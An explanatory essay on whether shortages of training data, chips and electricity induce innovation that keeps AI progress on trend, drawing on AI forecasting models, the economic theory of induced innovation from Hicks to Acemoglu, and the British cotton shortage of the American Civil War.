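# Induced innovation and AI forecasting: do shortages of data, chips and power call forth new sources of progress?

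## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Induced innovation is the economic hypothesis that when an input to production becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. John Hicks proposed it in a 1932 book about wages. It matters for AI forecasts because AI developers keep running short of training text, chips and electricity. If each shortage leads researchers to a new source of progress, a forecaster can extend the overall trend without knowing where the next gains will come from. Otherwise, progress should slow as the current sources run out.

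Forecasters who estimate how far each source of AI progress can grow tend to predict a slowdown, while those who extrapolate a single measure of overall capability predict none. Both groups can be right about the evidence they looked at only if new sources replace the exhausted ones about as fast as they run out. Induced innovation is one process that might supply those replacements.

### The drivers of AI progress

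Here, a driver is any source of AI progress that developers can increase or improve. Of these drivers, forecasters watch compute most closely. Compute means the number of arithmetic operations used to train, test or run AI models, and also the chips that perform them. According to *AI in 2030*, a report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. Data is the material that models learn from. For large language models this has mostly been human writing, which the model learns to predict piece by piece during pretraining, the long first phase of training. Datasets for general-purpose models recently grew by a factor of 2.7 each year.

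Training after pretraining is a newer driver of AI progress. Developers use a form of reinforcement learning in which they give the pretrained model problems with checkable answers, often in mathematics or programming, and strengthen whatever behavior led to correct answers. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, this method has produced models that reason through many intermediate steps before they answer. It needs much less human writing than pretraining because the model generates most of its own training material, though generating it uses compute.

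Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If a laboratory quadruples its chips in a year and better methods make each operation three times as productive, its effective compute grows twelvefold.

These drivers depend on one another. Epoch AI argues that the most valuable new algorithms have been those that let developers use more compute, and cites some evidence that finding them also requires compute for experiments. So a shortage of chips may slow both the growth of compute and progress in algorithms.

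### Top-down and bottom-up forecasts

Top-down extrapolation means extending the trend of an overall measure of capability without modelling its drivers. The usual example extends the trend in the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR gives AI agents more than a hundred software tasks and estimates how long each takes a human expert, mostly by paying experts to try. It then fits a curve of the agent's success rate against that human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon has doubled about every 196 days over the whole record, and about every 131 days since 2023.

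Going from 16-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks takes 3.3 doublings, which is 1.8 years at the slower pace and 1.2 at the faster. This calculation does not include the quantity of chips or text. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its existing tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

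A bottom-up forecast projects each driver, and the limits on it, and then combines them. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built one for the same METR measure. They write Y for the time horizon, C for training compute, E for the compute spent on experiments, and A for the multiplier that better algorithms supply:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ, with β and λ positive

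The first equation relates the horizon to effective compute. In the second, algorithms improve faster when researchers run more experiments, but each further percentage gain gets harder as A rises. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experimental compute grow together, and the past relation between compute and horizon holds, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Whitfill and colleagues then apply OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their model, this delays AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. The delay is seven years at 80% reliability.

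In this model, a compute shortage can only slow algorithmic progress, because it reduces the number of experiments. The equations include no prices, so expensive chips cannot prompt researchers to look for chip-saving methods. A proponent of induced innovation would want a term that speeds up algorithmic progress when compute is expensive. Whitfill and colleagues themselves call their assumption about algorithmic progress contestable.

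*Slowdown After 2028*, a forecast from 2025, is a clearer example of working through the list item by item. The compute of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55 times a year, mostly because developers kept spending more. On that path, a 2030 system would cost $770 billion. In the forecast, spending stops growing unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then, leaving only the improvement in chips per dollar, about 1.4 times a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold growth of 2022 to 2028 would then take until about 2050. Natural text also runs out around 2029, about when spending stops growing, and reasoning training, still new when the forecast appeared, might not scale.

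Forecasts that examine each driver of progress separately do not have to predict a slowdown, though. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI examined compute, investment, data, hardware and energy, and found no compelling reason for any of them to stop the trend before 2030. On that trend, the largest models would by then use 1,000 times the compute of the leading models at the time of writing. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, bases his forecast on the resources the human brain needs, and predicts faster progress than he would by extrapolating from present abilities. Still, lists of limits may lean toward pessimism because, as Eric Drexler argues in *The Bypass Principle*, an essay mostly about the adoption of AI, obstacles are concrete and obvious but the alternatives to them are not.

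Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, make the connection between the two kinds of forecast explicit. They treat capability as the product of several technologies, each of which follows an S-curve: fast growth, an inflection point, then a plateau. In their simplest version there are k technologies with inflection points spaced α apart in time:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

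Here x is time and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Each factor grows exponentially, at the same rate as the others, until it approaches its inflection point, and barely grows once it is well past it. The growth rate of the product is therefore roughly the number of technologies that have not yet reached their inflection points. With five technologies, it drops from five units to four, then three, and eventually to zero. To keep it steady, a new technology would have to arrive every α units of time and grow as fast as the one that just levelled off. On this view, anyone who extends METR's curve is predicting that breakthroughs will keep coming, and Ge and colleagues see no guarantee that they will.

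They fitted an S-curve to METR's results, found an inflection point in June 2025, and argued that a plateau might be near. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) ranks this first in a list of S-curves whose flattening forecasters predicted too early, and in November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues still found capabilities improving rapidly. They got the timing wrong, but the product of S-curves still flattens unless something keeps adding to it.

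### Binding constraints and scarcity prices

A limit on an input matters to the total only when it is a binding constraint, meaning that it holds back the total even when the other inputs are plentiful. One way to find the binding constraint is to convert every limit into the same unit. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* expresses the limits on chips and on data as the largest training run each would permit. It estimates that chip production would permit a run of about 9 × 10^29 operations, with a range from 10^29 to 5 × 10^30. The input that permits the smallest run is the binding constraint, and raising the other limits allows no larger run until that one rises.

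The scarcity price of an input is what one more unit of it is worth to its user. Where a market exists, this can show up as an ordinary price, such as the hourly rent of a chip. Inside a company, managers often allocate chips to research teams without a market. The scarcity price is then a shadow price, the extra value the company would get from one more unit. If V(C) is the most value a laboratory can get from C chips, the shadow price of a chip is the slope dV/dC. It is zero when the constraint does not bind, as the textbook chapter *The Shadow Value* notes, so a laboratory with idle chips gains nothing from another one.

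Shadow prices don't appear on invoices, but people inside companies do talk about them. In Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman describes many years of compute scarcity in which people's productivity depended directly on how much compute they had, and he calls the arguments over allocation the most intense the company has. Nvidia, the leading maker of the chips, runs short too. For *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs*, Goldman (2026) interviewed Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at Nvidia. His teams' main complaint is that they want more GPUs, the processors on which most AI runs, and the chief executive's answer is that those chips are sold. The shadow price of a GPU at Nvidia is therefore at least its sale price, since a customer would have paid more than $30,000 for each chip the researchers keep.

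### The four premises

To get from a shortage to an unbroken trend, the argument needs four things to be true.

1. The shortage raises a price, in a market or inside the company, that the people who choose research projects feel.
2. That price turns research toward ways round the shortage.
3. The research succeeds in time, before the shortage has pulled the total below its trend.
4. The gain is large enough to keep the total on trend.

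Nvidia is a decent example of the first two. Catanzaro told Goldman that the company's own shortage of GPUs drives its work to make its Nemotron models more efficient: "In a supply-constrained world, efficiency is also intelligence." This is one manager's account of his own product, and even if it is entirely right, it shows only that Nvidia's researchers worked on efficiency when they would otherwise have worked on something else. Their models may still have improved more slowly than they would have with all the chips the teams asked for, and the complaints suggest that the teams would rather have had the chips.

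The first two premises alone support a claim about the direction of research, but not about the rate of progress. Suppose a laboratory's compute grows fourfold a year and its algorithms improve threefold, so that its effective compute grows twelvefold. Chips then run short, and compute growth falls to twofold. The laboratory moves its best people to efficiency, and algorithmic progress speeds up from threefold to fourfold. The shortage has induced innovation, but effective compute now grows only eightfold a year. To stay on trend, algorithms would have had to improve sixfold a year, double their old pace.

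An older report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) takes roughly this position. CSET expected a slowdown in compute growth to push researchers away from simply using more compute. It saw promise in more efficient hardware and algorithms, but thought those gains were unlikely to make up fully for the slowdown.

Sometimes nobody funds a way around a limit. Alexander gives the example of airspeed records, which climbed through three or four generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometers an hour. He says the economic and political will to develop another generation was missing. The limit was real, but getting past it was worth too little to redirect much research.

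Alexander also gives the most confident version of the last two premises. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he predicts that if the present method stops turning scale into results, there will be a few months of confusion while the leading laboratories try out proposals they already have, and then scaling will resume where it left off. He expects this to be quick because the infrastructure already exists. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, took five years to get from publication in 2017 to ChatGPT, and most of that time went into scaling up. A new design could have huge amounts of compute from the start. This is a fair argument that a working replacement would spread quickly, but the size of the existing data centers has little bearing on whether any of the proposals works.

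### Three responses to a shortage

When an input runs short, its users can produce more of it, switch to known methods that need less of it, or invent new methods. Only invention is induced innovation. Because all three can keep a trend going for a while, it is easy to credit the wrong one.

Producing more of a scarce input mostly takes money and time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that renting chips takes almost no time, buying them about half a year, building a data center one to two years, and building a cutting-edge chip factory four to five. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait, enough to delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. Even so, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page. If AI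 progress stays on trend because those chips arrived, that is not evidence that scarcity led to innovation.

Known methods can ease a shortage immediately. A developer short of text can train on the same text several times. *Slowdown After 2028* cites a 2023 experiment in which about five passes worked nearly as well as five times as much fresh text, with some benefit up to fifteen. Five passes over 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) would then be almost as useful as 200 trillion fresh tokens. But the developer can gain this way only once, since passes beyond the fifteenth add little, and the demand for data is still growing.

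Invention has no such fixed limit, which is why the argument depends on it. It is also the hardest response to identify, because people invent input-saving methods for many reasons. In May 2026, OpenAI and five partners released a networking protocol that gets more performance out of large clusters of GPUs. OpenAI's announcement, *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), presents it as a way to make big training runs faster and more reliable. Such a protocol would be useful at any chip price. To count it as induced, we would need some reason to think it would have come later, or not at all, if chips had been cheap.

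The unused proposals on Alexander's shelf are hard to classify as either known or new. Getting one to work at full scale takes research, which a shortage may well prompt a laboratory to fund, but the idea itself came earlier, for other reasons. If laboratories get past their shortages this way, the trend depends on how many good proposals remain unused, and on whether anyone adds new ones while the old methods are still working.

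## How a rising input price is meant to steer invention

Hicks raised the subject in a book about wages, to explain why so many inventions save labor. Acemoglu (2014), in *Localized and Biased Technologies*, quotes the passage that later economists started from. Hicks wrote that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", one that economizes on whatever has become relatively expensive. If wages rise and machine prices stay the same, inventors should look for machines that replace workers.

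This claim is about the direction of invention, and Hicks left the mechanism vague. Thirtle and Ruttan (1986) summarize his later, longer account in *The Role of Demand and Supply in the Generation and Diffusion*. An invention arises for reasons other than scarcity and sets off an expansion, which uses up the available labor and raises wages. Growth would then peter out, except that high wages induce more labor-saving inventions, which Hicks called the "children" of the first. So even in Hicks's account, scarcity prolongs a boom that something else started. A forecaster who expects shortages to supply the next big source of AI progress is assuming that scarcity can do more than this.

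### Salter's objection

The economist W. E. G. Salter made the best-known objection in 1960. A competitive firm hires each input until the last unit brings in exactly what it costs. If wages rise, the firm cuts back on labor until the last unit of labor again brings in what it costs. No input is then expensive compared with what it yields, and a dollar saved on wages is worth the same as a dollar saved on machines. Salter wrote, "When labour costs rise, any advance that reduces total cost is welcome" (quoted in Thirtle and Ruttan).

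An AI developer whose electricity price has just tripled wants to lower its total costs. A better way of using chips helps it as much as a better way of using power if both save the same amount of money.

Stiglitz (2006), in *Samuelson and the Factor Bias of Technological Change*, also finds "shortage" hard to define. In standard theory, demand equals supply at the going price, so nothing is ever short, and it is hard to say what "high" wages are when productivity has risen too. He therefore includes labor costs beyond the wage. When unemployment is low, workers quit more readily and are harder to replace, so labor costs a firm more than it pays its workers. Similarly, a chip that arrives months late costs a laboratory more than its purchase price.

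Salter counted every design that engineers could work out from existing science as part of what firms can already do. On that definition, a firm that designs a new labor-saving machine is only substituting capital for labor, and almost nothing is left to call induced innovation. Thirtle and Ruttan therefore call his rejection of the idea partly a matter of semantics. They side more with the historian Nathan Rosenberg, who doubted that firms have a wide range of unused methods available. Someone has to do research before a firm can use a method it has never tried, so the methods firms can choose from today depend on earlier exploration. Salter would count adopting the unused proposals on Scott Alexander's shelf as substitution, while Rosenberg would count the work of getting them to run as invention.

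The economic historians Rothbarth and Habakkuk argued that nineteenth-century American manufacturers adopted labor-saving equipment because wages were high, and that wages were high because farming on plentiful land paid well. Peter Temin replied that neither had distinguished using more machinery per worker, which takes only money, from using better machinery.

The other part of the objection holds however the terms are defined. Firms do want to cut total cost, so a theory of induced innovation has to explain why they would care which price went up. According to Thirtle and Ruttan, William Fellner gave two early answers. A firm may find that its own purchases push up the price of a scarce input, so that using one unit less saves more than that unit's price. And even a firm too small to affect prices will adapt if it expects the shortage to last. Both answers are plausible for chips, which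 have a few very large buyers, but they make induced innovation depend on market power or foresight.

### A menu of possible inventions

Charles Kennedy in 1964 and Syed Ahmad in 1966 found a more general answer. They kept Salter's assumption that the firm minimizes total cost and added a limited set of inventions for it to choose from.

In Ahmad's version, each possible technology is a curve that shows the combinations of two inputs needed to make one unit of output. With a given amount of time and skill, a firm could develop any one of many such technologies. The innovation possibility curve is the outer edge of all their curves together. When wages rise, the firm at first keeps its existing technology and uses somewhat less labor. Over the following years, it develops the technology that is cheapest at the new wage. Research has meanwhile lowered costs across the whole set of possible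 technologies, so the new one may need less of both inputs. The firm aims for the lowest total cost, not to save labor as such, and the wage changes which invention achieves that.

Ahmad also warned that a long run of labor-saving inventions does not prove that wages caused it. The inventions available may save labor more easily than capital, whatever the price of each.

Yujiro Hayami and Vernon Ruttan tested this model on farming in Japan and the United States between 1880 and 1960. Mechanical inventions let one worker farm more land, while biological ones, such as crop varieties that respond well to fertilizer, raise the yield of each hectare. Hayami and Ruttan predicted that fertilizer use per hectare would rise as fertilizer became cheaper relative to land, and it did. Thirtle and Ruttan consider this strong support for the model, although Ruttan helped run the original test. But farmers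 would buy more fertilizer as it became cheaper even if nobody had bred new varieties, so the result is better evidence of a response to price than of invention. A stronger argument for invention is that the old varieties could not have made good use of so much fertilizer.

Kennedy put his menu in terms of speed. Suppose a firm can reduce the labor it needs per unit of output by p percent a year and the capital by q percent. It can have more of p only by giving up some q, and each further point of p costs it more q than the last. The line of best available pairs is the innovation possibility frontier. If labor's share of total cost is s_L and capital's is s_K, unit cost falls each year by

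s_L × p + s_K × q

The firm picks the point on the frontier where this sum is largest. There the slope of the frontier, dp/dq, equals −s_K/s_L, so a small step in either direction would lose as much as it gains. The firm therefore weights savings on each input by that input's share of cost. A firm that spends most of its money on labor will look mainly for ways to save labor, even if prices don't change.

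### An example with chips, power and staff

Suppose an AI developer spends 60 on chips, 10 on power and 30 on staff, for a total of 100. A method that uses 10% less power cuts total cost by 1%, and one that uses 10% fewer chips cuts it by 6%. Now suppose the price of power triples. If the developer keeps using the same amount of each input, its power bill rises to 30 and its total cost to 120. The 10% power saving now cuts total cost by 2.5%, which is still less than the 5% cut from the chip saving.

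Hicks and Salter were both partly right. The return to power-saving research has risen relative to everything else, as Hicks expected. But chips are still the better target unless power is much easier to save. Before the price rise, a power project was worth choosing only if its expected percentage saving was at least six times that of an equally costly chip project. After the rise, it has to be at least twice as large.

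How far the research would shift depends on the frontier, which is the set of best combinations of savings it could achieve. Suppose a year of research can achieve any set of percentage savings whose squares add up to 100. It could save 10% of one input and nothing of the others, or a little less than 6% of each. The best percentage saving on each input is then proportional to the amount spent on it.

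| Input | Cost before | Best saving before | Cost after | Best saving after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 60 | 8.8% | 60 | 8.2% |
| Power | 10 | 1.5% | 30 | 4.1% |
| Staff | 30 | 4.4% | 30 | 4.1% |

Power-saving almost triples, so the direction of research responds strongly, but the total saving responds much less. The new mix of research brings the developer's costs down from 120 to 112.7, compared with 112.9 under the old mix. Redirecting the research recovers only about 0.3 of the increase of 20, because the old mix was already saving a good deal of money. A large change in what researchers work on can therefore add very little to the total saving, though another frontier would give other figures, and a new line of research that was much better at saving power could add far more.

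Many useful ideas span more than one row of the table. A method that needs 10% fewer operations to train a model may save 10% of the chips and 10% of the power. This combined saving was worth 7 before the price rise and is worth 9 after it. More expensive power therefore raises the return to ordinary algorithmic work by 2, the same increase as for a 10% saving of power alone. Counting only papers about cooling or power supply would miss part of the response.

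Research takes time, so it should be guided by the price that will hold when the invention is ready. If the price of power triples for one year and the research takes two, the developer gains nothing by switching to research that saves power. Stiglitz makes the same point about wages, and adds that a firm should look even further ahead, because what it invents now determines what it can easily invent next.

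### Where the frontier comes from

Paul Samuelson and William Nordhaus asked where Kennedy's frontier came from. According to Christian (1993), in *The Simple Microeconomics of Induced Innovation*, they complained that Kennedy had replaced one assumed set of possibilities with another. Earlier models assumed that technology improved at some rate, while Kennedy's assumed a frontier that offers the firm a new set of improvements each year that nobody in the model pays for. Nordhaus wrote that the model needs "a new book of blueprints" to fall from the sky every period.

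This is the most damaging criticism in the debate for AI forecasting. In Kennedy's model, prices determine which point on the frontier firms choose, but the frontier's position determines how fast costs fall. Anyone who uses the model to argue that progress will stay on trend has already assumed the trend, by assuming that the frontier stays where it is. In the example above, the squares of the savings could add up to 100 this year and 50 the next, whatever the price of power.

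A frontier would probably shrink where firms use it most. Emmanuel Drandakis and Edmund Phelps, crediting Gary Becker, pointed out that a firm that saves labor year after year may run out of ways to do so. Kennedy's frontier takes no account of what the firm has already done. Nordhaus tried a version in which savings get harder as they approach a limit. Steady growth then required the stock of technological possibilities to drift in just the right direction by itself, which is close to assuming the answer again.

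Samuelson and Nordhaus also questioned the aim Kennedy gave the firm, and Acemoglu agrees with them. Kennedy's firm hires workers and machines to maximize profit but chooses inventions to cut current costs as fast as possible. It would be more natural for the firm to make both choices to maximize profit over time. Economists of the 1960s avoided this because a competitive market with many such firms cannot last. Doubling all inputs doubles output, and doubling the productivity of every input as well doubles it again, so a firm that can choose both always gains from getting bigger.

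#### Putting a price on research

*A Microeconomic Approach to Induced Innovation* (Binswanger, 1974) dropped the frontier and started from what researchers do. It borrowed a description of plant breeding from Robert Evenson and Yoav Kislev, in which each trial is a draw from a range of possible improvements and the breeder keeps only the best plant. If improvements between 0 and 10% are equally likely, the expected best of four trials is 8%, of nine trials 9% and of nineteen trials 9.5%. Each extra trial raises the expected best, but by less than the one before. A sensible firm stops when the next trial would cost more than it is likely to bring in, well before it has found every possible improvement.

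Binswanger then let a firm choose the amounts m and n of two lines of research. Both may save some capital and some labor, in different proportions. Its gain is

C_K × A(m, n) + C_L × B(m, n) − P_m × m − P_n × n

Here C_K and C_L are what the firm spends on capital and labor, A and B are the proportions of each that the research saves, and P_m and P_n are the prices of a unit of each kind of research. If an invention will be used for many years, C_K and C_L are the present values of the spending over those years.

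The incentive to save an input depends on the total amount spent on it, so neither its price nor its share of costs is enough to predict the direction of research. A 10% power saving is worth $100 million a year to a developer that spends $10 billion a year, 10% of it on power. The same saving is worth $300,000 to a developer that spends $10 million, 30% of it on power, and that wouldn't pay for much research. The cost and promise of each line of research also matter. Kamien and Schwartz (1968), in *Optimal "Induced" Technical Change*, found similarly that the best choice for a firm with a fixed research budget depended on its present technology, relative input prices and the relative costs of different kinds of improvement.

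Binswanger also found that Hicks's prediction can fail, which he called quite surprising. Suppose one line of research saves mostly chips and a little power, and another saves mostly power. A higher power price makes both lines more valuable. If researchers have nearly exhausted the power-saving line, most of the extra effort goes into the chip-saving line, and the new technology saves more chips relative to power than it would have at the old price. Hicks's prediction is more likely to hold when the research budget is fixed, because spending more on one line then means spending less on the other.

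When the research budget is not fixed, a more expensive input can lead a firm to do more research in total. This is the only case in these early models where scarcity affects the amount of research as well as its direction. But Christian proves, for a more general version of the model, that even if the firm responds to a higher input price with the best possible research, its unit cost (including the cost of the research) is still higher than it would have been without the price rise, and its profit is lower. The reason is that if the price rise had led the firm to a method that made its unit cost lower than before, that method would have been cheaper still at the old price, so the firm would already have chosen it.

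Costs can still fall over time as science advances, but the theorem implies that they fall less than they would have if the input had been cheap. The theorem also applies only to a firm that had already considered all its options. In practice, a shortage sometimes leads people to examine an idea they had wrongly ignored, or one firm's response to it proves useful to everyone else. A forecaster who counts on either effect is going beyond the standard theory of induced innovation.

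In AI, compute is an input to research as well as to the finished product, so a chip shortage raises both the price of research, which Binswanger calls P_m, and the spending that the research could save. If chip rents double, a method that saves 10% of a developer's chips is worth twice as much. If chips make up half the cost of the experiments needed to find that method, the experiments cost 50% more and the project becomes more attractive. If chips are the whole cost, the experiments cost twice as much and the incentive is unchanged. Compute-intensive research into saving power or staff becomes less attractive.

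Christian's model also shows how easily a shortage can get too much credit for new research. Higher demand for the product raises research spending even without a shortage, because a given percentage saving is worth more when output is larger. An AI boom can therefore cause both a chip shortage and more research into saving chips, and some of that research would have happened without the shortage.

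### Prices and market size

Acemoglu and Michael Kiley revived the subject in the late 1990s with a different kind of model. In Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2001), as in the 2014 article, firms that make goods buy or rent machines from inventors instead of inventing anything themselves. Each inventor has a monopoly on one type of machine. The producers take technology as given and compete as usual, which avoids the problem of firms that always gain from being bigger. The model is also a fair description of an industry in which laboratories buy chips from Nvidia.

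Each machine works with one of two inputs, Z or L. Inventors decide which input to design for by comparing profits, and a shortage of Z affects those profits in two opposite ways. Goods that need Z become more expensive, so each unit of Z equipped with a better machine earns more. This price effect draws inventors toward the scarce input, much as Hicks supposed. But there is also less Z for machines to work with, so inventors have fewer customers for machines that use Z. This market-size effect draws them toward the abundant input.

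Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily users can replace one input with another. (This σ is unrelated to the S-shaped function in Ge and colleagues' model.) If the price of Z relative to L rises by 1% and users cut their use of Z relative to L by 0.5%, σ is 0.5. If they cut it by 2%, σ is 2. Inputs with σ below 1 are gross complements, so a user who has less of one cannot do much with more of the other. Inputs with σ above 1 are gross substitutes.

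The dividing line is σ = 1 because when Z becomes scarcer relative to L, relative spending on Z rises if σ is below 1 and falls if it is above 1. Suppose the supply of Z halves relative to L. If σ is 0.5, Z's relative price has to rise fourfold before users will make do with half as much, so spending on Z relative to L doubles. If σ is 2, a price rise of 41% is enough, and relative spending on Z falls by 29%. If σ is exactly 1, the relative price doubles and relative spending does not change.

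In the example of the developer's electricity, power's share of the bill rose because the developer kept using the same amount. If it could have replaced power easily, with σ at 2, a tripling of power's relative price would have cut its relative use of power to a ninth of its earlier level and its relative spending on power to a third. Under Kennedy's rule, it should then have put less effort into saving power than before.

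Acemoglu's model gives this result a better foundation. Write N_Z for the number of types of machine that work with Z, and N_L for those that work with L. The profit from inventing another machine for Z, relative to one for L, is proportional to

(Z/L) × (N_Z Z / N_L L)^(−1/σ)

The first factor, the market-size effect, halves when Z/L halves. The second, the price effect, grows as effective Z (the quantity of Z multiplied by the technology that works with it) becomes scarcer. The same halving of Z/L multiplies the price effect by 4 if σ is 0.5, but only by 1.41 if σ is 2. Relative profit therefore doubles when σ is 0.5 and falls by 29% when σ is 2, as relative spending does.

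Inventors go on moving toward the more profitable side until it stops being more profitable. Each new machine for Z makes goods that use Z more plentiful, which lowers their price and the profit on the next machine. In the long run the two profits settle back into balance, and solving for that point gives

N_Z/N_L ∝ (Z/L)^(σ−1)

In the same model, the relative price of the inputs varies as (Z/L)^(−1/σ) when technology is fixed and as (Z/L)^(σ−2) after technology has adjusted. The table shows the effects of halving the supply of Z relative to L, with each figure given as a multiple of its starting value.

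| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative price of Z at first | 4 | 1.41 |
| Relative profit on new machines for Z at first | 2 | 0.71 |
| Relative technology for Z in the long run | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| Relative price of Z in the long run | 2.83 | 1 |

With σ at 0.5, inventors respond to the shortage by improving the technology for using Z by 41% relative to the technology for L. The halved supply of Z then does the work of 71% of the old supply, which eases the shortage but doesn't end it, and Z's relative price stays almost three times as high as before the shortage. With σ at 2, inventors turn away from Z. The technology for using it falls to half its former level relative to the technology for L, and the price ratio returns to its original level because demand for Z has fallen so far.

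If σ is above 2, the response is so strong that an input ends up relatively cheaper after it has become scarcer. Acemoglu is more interested in the reverse case, in which an input becomes more plentiful and its relative price rises in the long run. He uses the framework to discuss why technical change favored skilled workers over the 60 years before he wrote. As more people acquired skills, making tools for them became more profitable for inventors. From Hicks's argument alone, one would expect inventions that helped employers economize on whichever workers were getting scarcer. In the 2014 version, the threshold for σ falls below 2 if research on an input builds mainly on earlier research on that input.

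### Stretching the scarce input or improving its rival

A technology augments an input if it has the same effect as having more of that input. It is biased toward an input if it makes another unit of that input worth more relative to other inputs. A technology that augments an input is also biased toward it only if the inputs are substitutes.

Chips and power can be treated as strong complements, since a chip does nothing without electricity. A design that does twice the work per kilowatt-hour augments power, because a data center that adopts it is in the same position as one whose power supply has doubled. The data center now has power to spare and is short of chips, so another megawatt is worth less relative to another chip than it was before. The design therefore augments power but is biased against it.

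Suppose developers can easily use human-written and machine-generated training text in place of each other. A method that doubles the usefulness of generated text augments that input. Because generated text can replace human text almost anywhere, developers want more of it, and its value relative to human text rises. The method is therefore biased toward the input it augments.

In the formulas, relative technology affects the relative price of Z through the term (N_Z/N_L)^((σ−1)/σ). When σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, and a 41% improvement in technology for Z lowers its relative price from 4 to 2.83. When σ is 2, the exponent is +0.5, and letting that technology fall by half lowers the relative price from 1.41 to 1. Both responses reduce the value of the scarce input relative to the other one. Acemoglu proved in 2007 that, under very weak conditions, technology becomes biased against an input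 that becomes scarcer. Which input the technology augments depends on σ.

"Economizing" on a scarce input, to use Hicks's word, can mean two different kinds of research. When the input has no good replacement, researchers try to get more out of each unit of it. When it has one, they work on the replacement, and methods for using the scarce input may get less attention than they did when it was plentiful. Economists have looked for both patterns in historical shortages, mainly those of rare earths and cotton. The effect of a shortage of human text may likewise appear in work on generated text, so finding little research on getting more from each page would not show that the shortage had no effect.

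These formulas are all ratios. They predict how technology for one input will change relative to technology for another, and the ratio can be the same whether both improve quickly or both improve slowly. Acemoglu published a theorem in 2010 on the separate question of whether scarcity can raise the overall level of technology.

The predictions also assume that inventors choose what to work on by looking at profit. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz suggested in 1969 that methods improve mostly through use, with improvements confined to methods close to those that firms already use. If so, scarcity steers improvement away from the scarce input whatever σ is, because fewer people get to practice with it. Acemoglu thinks the induced-innovation models are closer to the truth, because learning through use leaves out the deliberate research that companies spend heavily on. AI developers do plenty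 of deliberate research, but they also learn from running large systems, and those who can't get chips miss that practice.

The harder problem for a forecaster is that σ can change. In the more general 2007 model, inventions can change how easily one input replaces another. Before anyone had a good way to train on generated text, σ between human and generated text was low, and a forecaster who measured it would have predicted research on getting more out of human text. A successful method for training on generated text raises σ and changes which kind of research is profitable next. Economists can estimate σ from how users responded to past prices, but those responses depended on the substitutes that existed at the time.

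## What shortages of cotton, oil and rare earths did to invention

The second premise is that a higher price turns research toward ways around a shortage. This is hard to test in a booming industry, because the boom can cause both the shortage and the research. Economists therefore look for shortages that began outside the industry, with a war, an embargo or a trade dispute. They compare inventions that would ease the shortage with similar inventions that would not.

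### Cotton during the American Civil War

In 1860, British mills got 77% of their raw cotton from the American South and 17% from India. The Civil War began in April 1861, and the Union navy blockaded the Southern ports. By 1862, India supplied 74% of Britain's cotton imports, but total imports had shrunk. At the worst point, the mills' output was down by about half.

Indian cotton was a poor replacement. Its small seeds clung to the fiber, and American saw gins tended to cut the fibers short. Shippers pressed the bales so tightly that the fibers were hard to pull apart, and middlemen added dirt and salt water to increase the weight. To use this cotton, mills needed better machines for the early stages of processing: gins to remove the seeds, openers and scutchers to loosen and clean the fibers, and carding machines that removed more of the dirt.

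Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, tested whether inventors supplied machines suited to Indian cotton. He used British patents from 1855 to 1876, by date of application, in 22 categories of machinery for preparing and spinning fiber. Three categories dealt with the problems of Indian cotton, and the other 19 served as the comparison group. During the American Civil War, patents in the three categories rose to about three times the level expected from the other 19. Patents for weaving and finishing machinery, which handles cotton after the dirt has been removed, did not increase.

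Chance is an unlikely explanation. Hanlon repeated the calculation for all 1,540 ways of choosing three categories from the 22, and virtually none gave as large an effect. In a much more cautious test, chance alone would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. The new patents weren't mostly trivial. Fewer than 18% of patent holders paid the fee to keep a patent in force after three years, and the patents they renewed increased at least as much as the rest, though that estimate is less certain.

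How quickly inventors responded depended on what they already knew. Patents for removing dirt during carding rose first, since many only modified parts of existing machines. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker, took 53 wartime orders to alter carding machines, covering at least 1,085 machines. Gin patents did not peak until 1863–64. British firms had little experience with gins, because Americans made their own and Indians used simple local ones. Dobson & Barlow seems to have made no gins before the war, and then introduced four designs in four years.

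The new machines appear to have worked. Hanlon estimates that mills lost 22% of the weight of Indian cotton as waste in 1862, compared with 9.6% for other cotton. By 1866–68, the loss on Indian cotton had fallen to between 15.5% and 17.9%, a drop of 19 to 30%, while the loss on other cotton had hardly changed. These figures are rough because the records give only the total waste, and Hanlon worked out the Indian part from India's share of the cotton the mills used.

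Prices provide a separate check. As Indian cotton became more plentiful relative to American cotton, its relative price fell, as expected. But the relative price began to climb in October 1862, and from 1863 until 1874 it stayed at or above its prewar level, although Indian cotton was still unusually plentiful. It was about the same in 1866, when 1.87 million bales of Indian cotton reached Britain, as in 1858, when only 361,000 did after a rebellion in India.

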